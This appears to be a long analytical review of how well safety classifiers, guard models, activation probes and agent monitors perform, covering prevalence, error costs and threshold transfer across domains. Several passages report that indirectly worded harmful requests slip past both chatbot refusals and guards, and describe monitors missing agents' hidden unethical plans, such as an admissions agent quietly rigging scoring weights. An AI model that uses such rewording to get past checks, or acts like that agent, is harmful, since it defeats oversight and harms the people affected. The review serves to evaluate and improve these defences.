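The prevalence of hate speech is less clear, since the key takeaways of the 2026 enforcement report give no number for it and the trend is disputed. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers research critical of the company and a spokesperson's reply that prevalence was stable throughout 2025, according to Meta's own data.

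For tool use, developers have released benchmarks of harmful agent runs, but there seems to be no published estimate of how often agents do harm in ordinary use.

The last column of this table shows the precision of an imaginary classifier that is better than most of those in Safety-Flag, with T = 0.90 and F = 0.01:

| Domain | What counts as harmful | Source | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
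| Clinical | Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | OpenAI | 0.05% | 4% |
| Clinical | Messages with signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI | 0.01% | 1% |
| Dialogue | Toxic prompts | Lin and colleagues | 7.1% | 87% |
| Dialogue | Violence and extremism | Yu and colleagues | 0.79% | 42% |
| Online harm | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta | 0.20% | 15% |
| Tool use | Harmful actions by agents | None found | Unknown | Unknown |

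High precision is possible even when harm is this rare. Meta reports that its enforcement precision averaged around 91% on Facebook in the first half of 2026. At a prevalence of 0.2% and a true-positive rate of 0.90, that precision would require a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, or one benign post in 5,600. The lowest false-positive rate among the guards and models in Safety-Flag is 3.8%. The comparison is loose because Meta's figure is self-measured, averaged over many policies and may reflect human review as well as classifiers.

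### A crisis filter at 2% prevalence

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter from the health company Verily that uses a prompted language model to detect mental-health crises. Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and own equity in it.

Their main test set has 1,800 messages simulated with language models. Half describe a crisis, such as suicidal intent, abuse or psychosis, and half concern routine health matters. Two clinicians labelled the messages and almost always agreed. The filter missed 9 crises and raised 7 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992.

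On this balanced set, 99% of the filter's flags are correct. Nelson and colleagues project that this precision would fall to 72% (95% interval 58% to 82%) if 2% of messages described a crisis. They conclude that even the best filters will raise too many false alarms to run without human oversight, and recommend using theirs as a screening tool.

They make the same projection for two general-purpose guardrails. NVIDIA's would have a precision of 6%, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint would have a precision of 90%, the highest of the three. But the endpoint missed 523 of the 900 crises, and its high precision would do little to make up for that in a crisis service.

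The endpoint's projected 90% precision also depends on a single false alarm among 900 benign messages. Two false alarms would have lowered it to about 79%, and none would have raised it to 100%. Projecting precision from a balanced benchmark generally has this problem, because when harm is rare, precision depends mainly on a very small false-positive rate, which a few hundred benign items can't measure accurately.

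Verily's 72% is probably optimistic for other reasons. The non-crisis messages cover topics such as appointments, insurance and laboratory results, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis, and 91% of the crisis messages state the risk directly. On a second set of 794 messages written by people, the filter's false-positive rate was 14.1%. With that rate and a sensitivity of 0.982, its precision at 2% prevalence would be 12%.

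The 2% rate is also an assumption. Crises may well be that common in a mental-health service, but they would not be in a general chatbot. If 0.05% of messages were suicidal, as OpenAI estimates, the filter's precision would be about 6%, even with the error rates from its own test set.

### Agents at a borrowed 8%

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict that an agent's run will end in an unethical act. The monitor receives only the steps before that act, each of which looks harmless. In one example, an agent running university admissions revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors, in order to favour certain candidates later. Every unethical run has an ethical counterpart on the same task, so the benchmark is class-balanced.

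The paper also reports precision at a prevalence of 8%, using the formula above:

| Monitor | F1 on the balanced benchmark | Unethical runs missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 0.349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.796 | 26.8% | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 0.727 | 31.8% | 0.445 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 0.896 |

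Gemma3-27B has the best F1 on the balanced benchmark and the worst precision at 8%. *PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical runs and has at least 70% precision. None of the seven monitors in this test meets both conditions.

The 8% is roughly the share of user queries to chatbots in ToxicChat and WildChat that were malicious. But a monitor for agents has to detect misbehaviour by the model, which could be much rarer or, under attack, more common. The paper acknowledges that the two rates differ and uses the first only as the closest available proxy.

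Qwen3-30B's precision of 0.892 implies a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. If one run in 1,000 were unethical, its precision would be about 9%. GPT-5.4's perfect score is also uncertain, because the benchmark has at most 1,000 ethical runs. Even with no false alarms in 1,000 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-positive rate extends to about 0.4%. At the same prevalence of unethical runs, that rate would mean a precision of only 15%.

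### Weighting kinds of harm by frequency

A benchmark's mix of harms can be as unrealistic as its share of harmful items. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of harm by how often that harm occurs in real use. They apply this to how often chatbots fail to refuse harmful requests. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic (a table in the paper's main text swaps some values for violence and sexual content, so these come from its appendix):

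| Kind of harm | Requests not refused | Share of real traffic | Expected failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The failure rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but sexual content leads to nearly ten times as many expected failures because users ask for it more often. Yu and colleagues note that WildChat is not a representative sample, so the estimates are meant to show orders of magnitude.

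The same weighting works for a safety classifier if the miss rate replaces the failure rate. Suppose a classifier misses half of the self-harm messages and 5% of each of the other three kinds. Its recall is 84% if the four kinds count equally and 95% if they count by frequency. Weighting by frequency correctly predicts the total number of misses, but it almost hides the failure on self-harm, which may be the most serious one.

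Yu and colleagues therefore also weight by severity. In a trial on mental-health conversations with American teenagers, they estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in suicide-attempt scenarios is about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's. Both models gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases, and most of the difference in estimated harm comes from the assumption that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Such an estimate can help a regulator decide where to look first, but it provides little evidence about which model is safer.

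### What does each error cost?

Hu combines prevalence and the cost of errors in one formula:

$$R=(1-\pi)F+\pi\lambda(1-T)$$

Here λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. If λ is 10, one miss is as bad as ten false alarms. R is the average cost per item, with one false alarm as the unit. Hu uses the formula to find the cheapest of the six general-purpose models at each combination of π and λ:

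| Cost of a miss (λ) | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 5 | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 10 | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma-2-9B |

OLMo misses 54% of harmful items but flags only 10% of benign ones, which is an advantage when nearly everything is benign. At π = 1% and λ = 10, its weighted error is 0.99 × 0.098 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.541 = 0.15 per item, compared with 0.19 for Qwen2.5-32B. Hu describes OLMo as the preferred model when at most 5% of content is harmful, but at 5% this holds only if a miss counts less than about 3.6 times as much as a false alarm.

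### When is it cheaper to flag nothing?

Hu's comparison leaves out the option of not using a classifier. If nothing is flagged, T and F are both zero, so the cost is πλ. The following comparison uses the same formula and Hu's published error rates, but Hu did not make it.

At π = 1% and λ = 10, flagging nothing has an expected loss of 0.10 per item, compared with 0.15 for OLMo. Flagging nothing also has a lower loss in the other four cells of the table where OLMo is the best model. If flagging nothing is an option, OLMo never has the lowest loss at any prevalence or λ. At 1% prevalence, for example, OLMo has a lower loss than flagging nothing only when λ exceeds 21, but Qwen2.5-32B has a lower loss than OLMo from about 19 upward. OLMo does well in the table mainly because, of the six models, it comes closest to flagging nothing.

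Some other classifiers beat this baseline. At π = 1% and λ = 10, the cost is 0.081 for GPT-4.1-mini and, with the Ethics items excluded, 0.082 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.088 for ShieldGemma. They don't appear in the table because it covers only the six general-purpose models.

A classifier is worth running when its cost is below πλ, which simplifies to

$$\lambda>\frac{(1-\pi)F}{\pi T}$$

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms for each harmful item caught. In other words, catching one harmful item has to be worth the false alarms that come with it. These are the lowest values of λ at which four classifiers pay off:

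| Classifier | 1% harmful | 0.05% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.5 | 152 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3 | 146 |
| Verily's filter, on its own simulated messages | 0.8 | 16 |

Whether these values are reasonable depends on the harm and on what happens after a flag. Missing a suicidal message could easily be a thousand times worse than showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it. In that case even Qwen2.5-32B is worth running at a prevalence of 0.05%. If a flag sends the police to someone's home, a false alarm does far more harm and λ is much lower. For a platform that automatically deletes rude comments, λ may be close to 1, in which case none of the general-purpose models or guards in Safety-Flag would be worth using at 1% prevalence.

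Hu's table stops at λ = 10, so it leaves out the severe harms for which operators most need a classifier. Operators can also raise λ by choosing a milder response to flags. Hossain and colleagues penalize sending an agent's plan back for revision a tenth as much as blocking it, so switching from blocking to revision would multiply λ by ten. If a classifier has an adjustable threshold, raising it far enough is equivalent to flagging nothing, so with a well-chosen threshold the classifier should never do worse than that baseline.

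The formula weights every false alarm equally. At 1% prevalence, Qwen2.5-32B would flag 19% of all traffic, more than most review teams could read. Reviewers who see twenty harmless items for each harmful one may also start to dismiss flags too quickly, and would then miss more harmful items.

Safety-Flag may make classifiers look worse than they would be in use, because many of its benign items resemble harmful ones. At π = 1% and λ = 10, Qwen2.5-32B beats flagging nothing if its false-positive rate is below 9.2%, about half its benchmark average of 18.6%. The rate was 28% on XSTest and 6% on ToxiChat dialogues. The model's expected loss per item would be 0.28 with its XSTest error rates and 0.065 with its ToxiChat error rates. Most benign messages on a real service are probably easier to classify than XSTest's deliberately tricky safe questions, so the model might well be worth running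 there. The operator would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own benign traffic to find out.

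## Do error rates measured on a benchmark hold on real traffic?

Correcting a benchmark result for prevalence is not enough if the items within each class differ between the benchmark and real traffic. A false-positive rate is an average over benign items that vary in difficulty, so it changes with their mix, even if the classifier flags each kind of item at the same rate.

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of easy benign messages and 30% of difficult ones, such as harmless questions with violent words in them. If a share h of the benign messages is difficult, the false-positive rate is

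$$F=0.30\,h+0.01\,(1-h)$$

The last column of this table gives the precision when 1% of messages are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of those:

| Setting | Difficult share of benign messages | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A, full of tricky cases | 50% | 15.5% | 6% |
| Benchmark B, with only easy cases | 0% | 1.0% | 48% |
| An ordinary chatbot | 2% | 1.6% | 37% |
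| A chatbot for crime writers | 20% | 6.8% | 12% |

More than a third of the classifier's flags would be correct on the ordinary chatbot, but benchmark A makes it look nearly useless there. Benchmark B overstates its precision for the crime writers by a factor of four. Safety-Flag probably understates precision, as benchmark A does, and Verily's simulated messages probably overstate it, as benchmark B does.

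Differences this large also occur in practice. A guard fine-tuned in Karne (2026), *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, flagged 0.7% of harmless chatbot prompts as originally worded and 16.1% of the same prompts when they were worded less directly. If half of a service's users wrote in the less direct way, the guard's false-positive rate would be 8.4% at the same threshold. The true-positive rate likewise depends on the share of harmful items that are easy to recognise.

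An operator could correct both average error rates if they knew the error rate for each kind of item and how common each kind was in traffic. Operators rarely know either, so the safest test is to run the classifier on a random sample of real traffic that people have labeled.

### One day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, ran such a test for hate speech. They took the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, removed retweets, and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

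Three annotators read each of the 240,000 tweets, and the majority decided whether it was hateful, offensive or neutral. Offensive tweets contain insults or swearing but, unlike hateful ones, don't attack anyone for a characteristic such as religion or gender. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

The classifiers were the most downloaded open hate-speech models for each language or country as of August 2024, Perspective API, and two general-purpose models with eight billion parameters. Tonneau and colleagues also ran them on a sample of the existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of examples written to test known difficulties in detecting hate. Average precision, averaged over all classifiers, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

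The two general-purpose models did worst, but the scoring put them at a disadvantage. Each model classified a tweet three times, and the tweet's score was the share of "hateful" verdicts. That allows only four scores, too few to rank 20,000 tweets well.

### How much of the drop comes from prevalence?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate real-world performance. But only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, so a score of 9.4% is about 13 times the chance level. The same classifiers would have scored much higher on a sample with a larger share of hateful tweets.

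They did not repeat the test at equal prevalence, but the odds formula for precision allows a rough check. In the seven Twitter datasets that Zhang and Luo compared, between 5.8% and 31.6% of tweets were hateful. If a classifier had 40% precision when 5.8% of tweets were hateful, and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 7% when only 0.7% were hateful. If it had 40% precision at 31.6% instead, its precision at 0.7% would be 1%.

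Both figures are below the 9.4% that the classifiers achieved. This calculation is inconclusive, because average precision covers many thresholds and the academic datasets vary, but it suggests that prevalence alone could account for the whole average drop. The classifiers may even rank random tweets better than academic ones, plausibly because keyword searches fill academic datasets with benign posts that resemble hate.

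*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026), a larger follow-up, shows the effect of prevalence more directly. Annotators labeled 540,000 tweets from the same day, and the study estimates that 0.29% were hateful, less than half of the HateDay figure. One likely reason is that the study followed Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, whereas HateDay also counts attacks on political groups.

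The 3.2% of tweets that the best classifier for each language scored highest included about half of the hateful tweets. In a sample of 100,000 tweets, the top 3.2% would contain 145 of the 290 hateful tweets and 3,055 others. A threshold at that point has a true-positive rate of 50%, a false-positive rate of 3.1% and a precision of 4.5%. At the same threshold, the precision would be 94% on a class-balanced sample of the same kinds of tweets.

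These error rates are close to ShieldGemma's on Safety-Flag, where it misses 50% of harmful items and flags 3.8% of benign ones. By that standard, the hate-speech classifiers' error rates on real tweets are not unusually high, but very few of those tweets are hateful. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold with both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1, which gave a verdict without a score, reached high recall only with very low precision. They therefore recommend using classifiers to choose what human moderators read. Even then, catching more than 80% of the hate on HateDay would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets.

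### What else differed on real tweets?

Prevalence can't easily explain why some classifiers changed places. These are the average precisions of two open models and Perspective API:

| Language | Classifier | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | RoBERTuito | 72.6% | 8.2% |
| Spanish | Perspective API | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Indonesian | DeHateBERT | 90.2% | 3.5% |
| Indonesian | Perspective API | 65.5% | 11.1% |

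Within each language, both classifiers faced the same drop in prevalence, yet the one that led on the academic datasets did far worse on HateDay. The academic collections combine all the public datasets the researchers could find, so they probably include some that the open models trained on. Tonneau and colleagues also note that Perspective API's developers optimised it for real-world use.

The content differed in two other ways. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, and made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets on average. Political hate was also more common than in most academic datasets. In the German-language sample, 66% of hateful tweets attacked political groups. In ten of the twelve samples, political hate was over-represented among the hateful tweets that classifiers failed to place in their top 1%.

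Comparisons between countries again mix differences in content with differences in prevalence. Perspective API scored 42.9% on Indian tweets and 12.3% on American ones. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that research on India has concentrated on the kinds of hate that are common there. But hate was also more prevalent in the Indian sample, at 1.7% of tweets compared with 0.5% in the American one. That difference alone would raise a precision of 12.3% to about 33%, with no change in error rates. The scores are also very uncertain where hate is rare. Kenya's sample contains only 31 hateful tweets, and its score is 9.1% plus or minus 6.1 points.

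### A self-harm detector meets chatbot logs

The error rates themselves changed in a study of IBM's self-harm detector. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a small neural network on Reddit posts, labelling every post from r/SuicideWatch as self-harm and every post from r/teenagers as benign. On held-out posts, the detector flagged 96.0% of those from r/SuicideWatch and 1.8% of those from r/teenagers. A high score on this test is weak evidence that the detector recognises self-harm, because the forums differ in many other ways that a word count might pick up.

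They then ran it on 20,000 user prompts and model responses from an internal platform. Five people had labelled these logs, and only items on which all five agreed went into the test. The published rates imply that about 89 items, or 0.4%, concerned self-harm. The middle column shows what would have happened if only the prevalence had changed:

| | Expected from the Reddit error rates | Observed on the logs |
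|---|---|---|
| Self-harm items caught | 85 of 89 | 32 of 89 |
| Benign items flagged | 352 | 74 |
| Precision | 19% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The detector's serious failure was that it now missed 64% of the self-harm items, which its accuracy did not reflect at all. Zhang and Ren describe it as almost unusable because of false refusals, but its false-positive rate improved from 1.8% to 0.4%. Its precision fell from 98% to 30%, though the change in prevalence alone would have lowered it further.

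Zhang and Ren had two hypotheses about the cause:

- Text from a language model differs from text written by people.
- People use language models for many more topics than the two forums cover.

The paper reports five experiments without numbering them. The first seems to be the test on the logs and on a second internal set of 6,000 examples, which had too few self-harm items to support firm conclusions (about eight among the questions). Two others address the first hypothesis. Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts, and the detector's recall fell from 96% to 70% while its false-positive rate barely changed. They also compared each post with its paraphrase on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, and more than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

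This shows that the detector is sensitive to rewording, but machine authorship may not be the cause. In one published example, the paraphrase is much shorter than the post and leaves out most of the writer's account of being lonely. The detector might have misclassified a human-written summary too.

The last two experiments address the second hypothesis and provide the remedies. Zhang and Ren ran the original detector on logs, had people check what it flagged, and used the false alarms as new training examples. One retrained version has three classes: self-harm, ordinary Reddit posts, and the false alarms. The other has two classes and drops the r/teenagers posts.

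| Detector | Self-harm items caught | Benign items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 of 89 | 74 | 30% |
| Three classes | 83 of 89 | 18 | 82% |
| Two classes | 85 of 89 | 28 | 75% |

Both versions still caught 96% to 97% of the self-harm posts from Reddit. IBM's detector runs inside OneShield, a framework in which a separate component decides what to do with each flag.

The size of the improvement on the logs is surprising, though. New benign examples should reduce false alarms, but recall also rose, from 36% to more than 93%. Perhaps the detector had relied on differences in style between the two forums and could no longer do so. Overlap could also explain the improvement, because the new training examples came from the same logs as the test items, and the paper does not say that the researchers kept them separate. The experiments also can't be used to distinguish between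 the two hypotheses, since the added logs differ from Reddit in both topic and authorship.

### Ten guards on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The new harmful prompts were deliberately hard to recognise. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%, a drop of 57.2 percentage points and the largest in the study.

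The two sets have very different mixes of classes, though. About 38% of the public prompts are benign, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything therefore loses accuracy on the new set even if it recognises harm equally well in both. Recall can be worked out from the published figures, within a range that allows for any result on the ten benign new prompts:

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful flagged, public | Harmful flagged, new |
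|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 34% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 85% | 47% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56% | 50% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51% | 25% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Flagging everything | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop comes from the change in class mix. Qwen3Guard's drop mostly reflects worse detection of harmful prompts, since it caught nine in ten of the public ones but only about a third of the new ones.

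A guard can have a small gap between its performance on public and new prompts because it does poorly on both, and one that guessed at random would have no gap. Young argues that this gap should be the primary metric for guards, and names Granite Guardian 3.2 as the best at generalising because its gap is only 6.5 points. Granite Guardian 3.2 caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged 34% of the benign prompts. Granite Guardian 3.3 has a gap of 38 points, but it is the better choice of the two because it did about as well on the new prompts and much better on the public ones.

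Granite Guardian 3.2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard also failed in a way that a table of accuracies doesn't show. In 11% to 14% of their responses, they answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

### Did the guards train on the test data?

*Benchmark contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes items from the benchmark, or close copies of them. The model may then recognise those items without being able to detect similar harm elsewhere. Young suggests that contamination may have caused the drop, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

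The size of the drop and the age of the data both fit this explanation. Some of the public jailbreak prompts date from 2022 and 2023, so guard developers had plenty of time to collect them. Overlap did occur with the WildGuard and Aegis guards in Hu's comparison.

Even without copied items, a test can be too close to the training data. *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie*, in which testing on held-out items from the training datasets inflated AUROC by up to 8.4 points compared with leaving out whole datasets. One version of *GuardNet*'s own attack detector had an F1 of 0.87 on 50 prompts that a language model had generated for the study, but 0.67 on 200 prompts from an outside benchmark. Half of those 200 prompts were harmful, so flagging all of them would also give an F1 of 0.67.

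The main argument against contamination as the explanation for Young's results is that the new prompts are harder. Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to get past guards, so a guard that had seen neither set would probably also do worse on the new one.

Karne's results support this alternative. Karne compared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. The three versions of each request ask for the same thing but differ in how explicitly they state it, and a language model wrote two of them. Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of the indirect versions, 89% of the direct ones and 99% of the blunt ones.

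The guard flagged 94% of the direct and blunt versions combined, although at least half of them were new text whose exact wording it can't have memorised. Explicit wording therefore seems to matter more than familiar wording. Contamination is still possible, because the underlying requests were public and the guard might recognise them when reworded. A better test would compare public prompts with new ones of equal difficulty.

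### What does a classifier add to a model that already refuses?

A classifier that screens requests to a chatbot is a second line of defence, because the chatbot already refuses many harmful requests. Recall counts every harmful request equally, but a flag prevents a harmful answer only if the chatbot would have given one. If the chatbot would answer a share A of harmful requests, and the classifier's recall on those is T_A, then the share that still gets a harmful answer is

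$$A\,(1-T_A)$$

Karne measured both quantities. Karne sent each request eight times to the chatbot, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT, and counted the request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the 647 indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

Of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, 297 (86%) received at least one answer that two separate graders both judged harmful as a response to the original request.

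Karne set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat. The seven classifiers include two activation probes and Latent Guard, which compares the model's activations on a prompt with its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. This is their recall on the indirect versions:

| Classifier | All 647 requests | Requests the model refused | Requests the model answered |
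|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% |

All seven guards did worse on the requests that the chatbot answered. Qwen3Guard misses 60% of the indirect versions overall, so if it and the chatbot failed independently, about 204 of the 340 answered requests would get past it. About 252 did. With blunt wording, the guard's recall was 99%, but only 9 of its roughly 640 flags were on requests that the chatbot would have answered.

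Some of this is unavoidable because the chatbot answered only 9% of the requests in their original wording. Even a classifier with equal recall on refused and answered requests would make 91% of its catches on requests the chatbot refuses anyway. The lower recall on answered requests is more worrying, because those are the ones a classifier needs to catch. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the difference is small on indirect requests, but on direct ones it caught 78% of those the chatbot refused and 39% of those the chatbot answered.

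Combining classifiers did not help much, because they tend to miss the same requests. Each pair flagged a request if either classifier did, with the combined false-positive rate held to 1%. No pair let fewer harmful requests through than the best single classifier.

Karne attributes the shared weakness to explicit wording, which both the chatbot and the classifiers seem to treat as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect wording, then added it to the activations on indirect requests. The text stayed the same, but the share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A difference calculated from harmless prompts alone raised the share to 96%, while a random change of equal size had almost no effect.

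Flagging a request that the model refuses can still be useful, although Karne claims it adds nothing. A model that refuses eight times may comply on the ninth, and a series of flags can alert an operator to a user who keeps trying. The table also doesn't give recall on real traffic, because its requests come from benchmarks and nobody has measured how often real users word harmful requests indirectly. An operator can apply the method to its own system by sending the model a sample of harmful requests and calculating recall separately for the requests the model answers.

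Retraining can reduce the gap. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, the guard's recall on held-out indirect requests that the model answers rose from 24% to 98%. But the retrained guard also flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, apparently because it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data lowered that rate to 1.1%, with recall at 89%. Both retrained versions flagged less than 1% of harmless prompts in their original wording, so testing only on those prompts would not have revealed the difference.

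## Does a threshold set in one domain hold in another?

A threshold set in one domain often does not hold in another, even if the classifier ranks items equally well in both. If all scores are a little higher in the new domain, the ranking stays the same but more items exceed the threshold.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ_B, harmful scores follow one with mean μ_H, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold t,

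$$F=1-\Phi(t-\mu_B),\qquad T=1-\Phi(t-\mu_H),\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H-\mu_B}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Let the benign mean be 0 and the harmful mean 2. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of benign items and 64% of harmful ones. The table shows what the same threshold does after the scores move. The last column assumes that 1% of items are harmful.

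| Change in the new domain | AUROC | Benign flagged | Harmful flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 5.0% | 64% | 11% |
| Both means rise by 0.5 | 0.92 | 12.6% | 80% | 6% |
| Both means fall by 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.6% | 44% | 22% |
| Only the benign mean rises by 0.5 | 0.86 | 12.6% | 64% | 5% |

AUROC depends only on the distance between the two means, so it stays at 0.92 when both move together. When they move up, the classifier catches more harmful items but raises two and a half times as many false alarms. When they move down, it misses more than half of the harmful items but its precision doubles, so an operator who only checked whether flags were correct would think the classifier had improved.

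When both means have moved by 0.5, moving the threshold by 0.5 restores the original error rates exactly. If only the benign scores have risen, raising the threshold to 2.145 would bring the false-positive rate back to 5%, but recall would fall to 44% because the classifier now separates the classes less well.

The same shift in scores multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the threshold is strict. When both means rise by 0.5, a false-positive rate of 5% becomes 12.6%, but one of 0.1% becomes 0.48%, nearly five times the target. Operators need strict thresholds when harm is rare, so this problem is greatest in those settings.

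### Twenty regulatory domains

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* measures how well thresholds transfer between the 20 regulatory domains of OmniCompliance. For each domain, the researchers built their activation probe and set its threshold, then applied both to the other 19 domains, which gives 380 ordered pairs of domains.

| | Same domain | Another domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average, at least 0.79 in every pair |
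| Compliant texts flagged, threshold set for 5% | 5% | Median 7%, 95th percentile 26–31% |
| Compliant texts flagged, threshold set to catch 95% of violations | 28% | Mean 35%, 95th percentile 77–94% |
| Accuracy, threshold midway between the classes | 0.903 | 0.880 on average, 0.556 in the worst cases |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.023 | 0.156 on average, 95th percentile 0.40 |

The probe ranked texts almost as well in other domains as in its own. A threshold set to flag 5% of compliant texts in one domain also held up fairly well in a typical pair of domains, flagging 7% in the second. But in about one pair in twenty, it flagged at least 26%. In the two-normal model, an increase from 5% to 7% corresponds to a shift in benign scores of less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and an increase from 5% to 26% corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation. An operator who reuses a threshold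 in a new domain can't tell how well it holds there without labelled items from that domain.

Average accuracy fell by only two points, but in the worst cases the probe did little better than a coin toss on this balanced dataset. Calibration worsened more. The researchers fitted a logistic curve in one domain to convert the probe's scores to probabilities, and the calibration error was nearly seven times as large when they used that curve in another domain.

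The samples are small, with at most 100 compliant test texts per domain and only 16 in the smallest. If a researcher set a threshold on 100 texts and tested it on 100 more from the same domain, chance alone would produce a false-positive rate above about 11% roughly one time in twenty. Chance could therefore explain some of the spread, but not rates of 26% to 31%. The two ends of that range probably come from calculating the percentile over all 380 pairs and over the 210 pairs among the 15 largest domains.

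The experiment used one billion-parameter Llama model and one family of tasks, whose texts all share a format. This probably helps explain why ranking transferred so much better here than in the leave-one-distribution-out test, where the probe's mean AUROC was 0.73. Thresholds can therefore fail even between closely related domains. The experiment did not test larger moves, such as from chatbot prompts to social-media posts, where both the ranking and the threshold could change.

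### Safety guards on regulatory cases

A threshold can also be too high for a new domain. When the same researchers ran general safety guards on OmniCompliance, Qwen3Guard flagged only about 8% of the violations and 0.2% of the compliant cases. It generally scored violations higher than compliant cases, but nearly all the scores were below the threshold.

The researchers then set new thresholds using labelled cases from each regulatory domain. They did this once with ten pairs of cases and once with all the calibration data. These are the F1 scores:

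| Classifier | AUROC | Original threshold | Reset with ten pairs | Reset with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| Prompted Llama model (8B) | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| Activation probe | 0.952 | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.895 |

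Qwen3Guard's F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.80 without any change to the model, so most of its apparent failure came from the threshold. The paper draws this conclusion for the guards in general, but the evidence is weaker for Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. Even with all the calibration data, both stay below 0.67, the F1 for flagging everything on this balanced dataset. The researchers evidently didn't choose the thresholds to maximise F1, or these scores would be at least about 0.67. If each guard may flag 10% of compliant cases, Qwen3Guard catches 70% of violations and Llama Guard 3 only 33%, a gap that a new threshold can't close.

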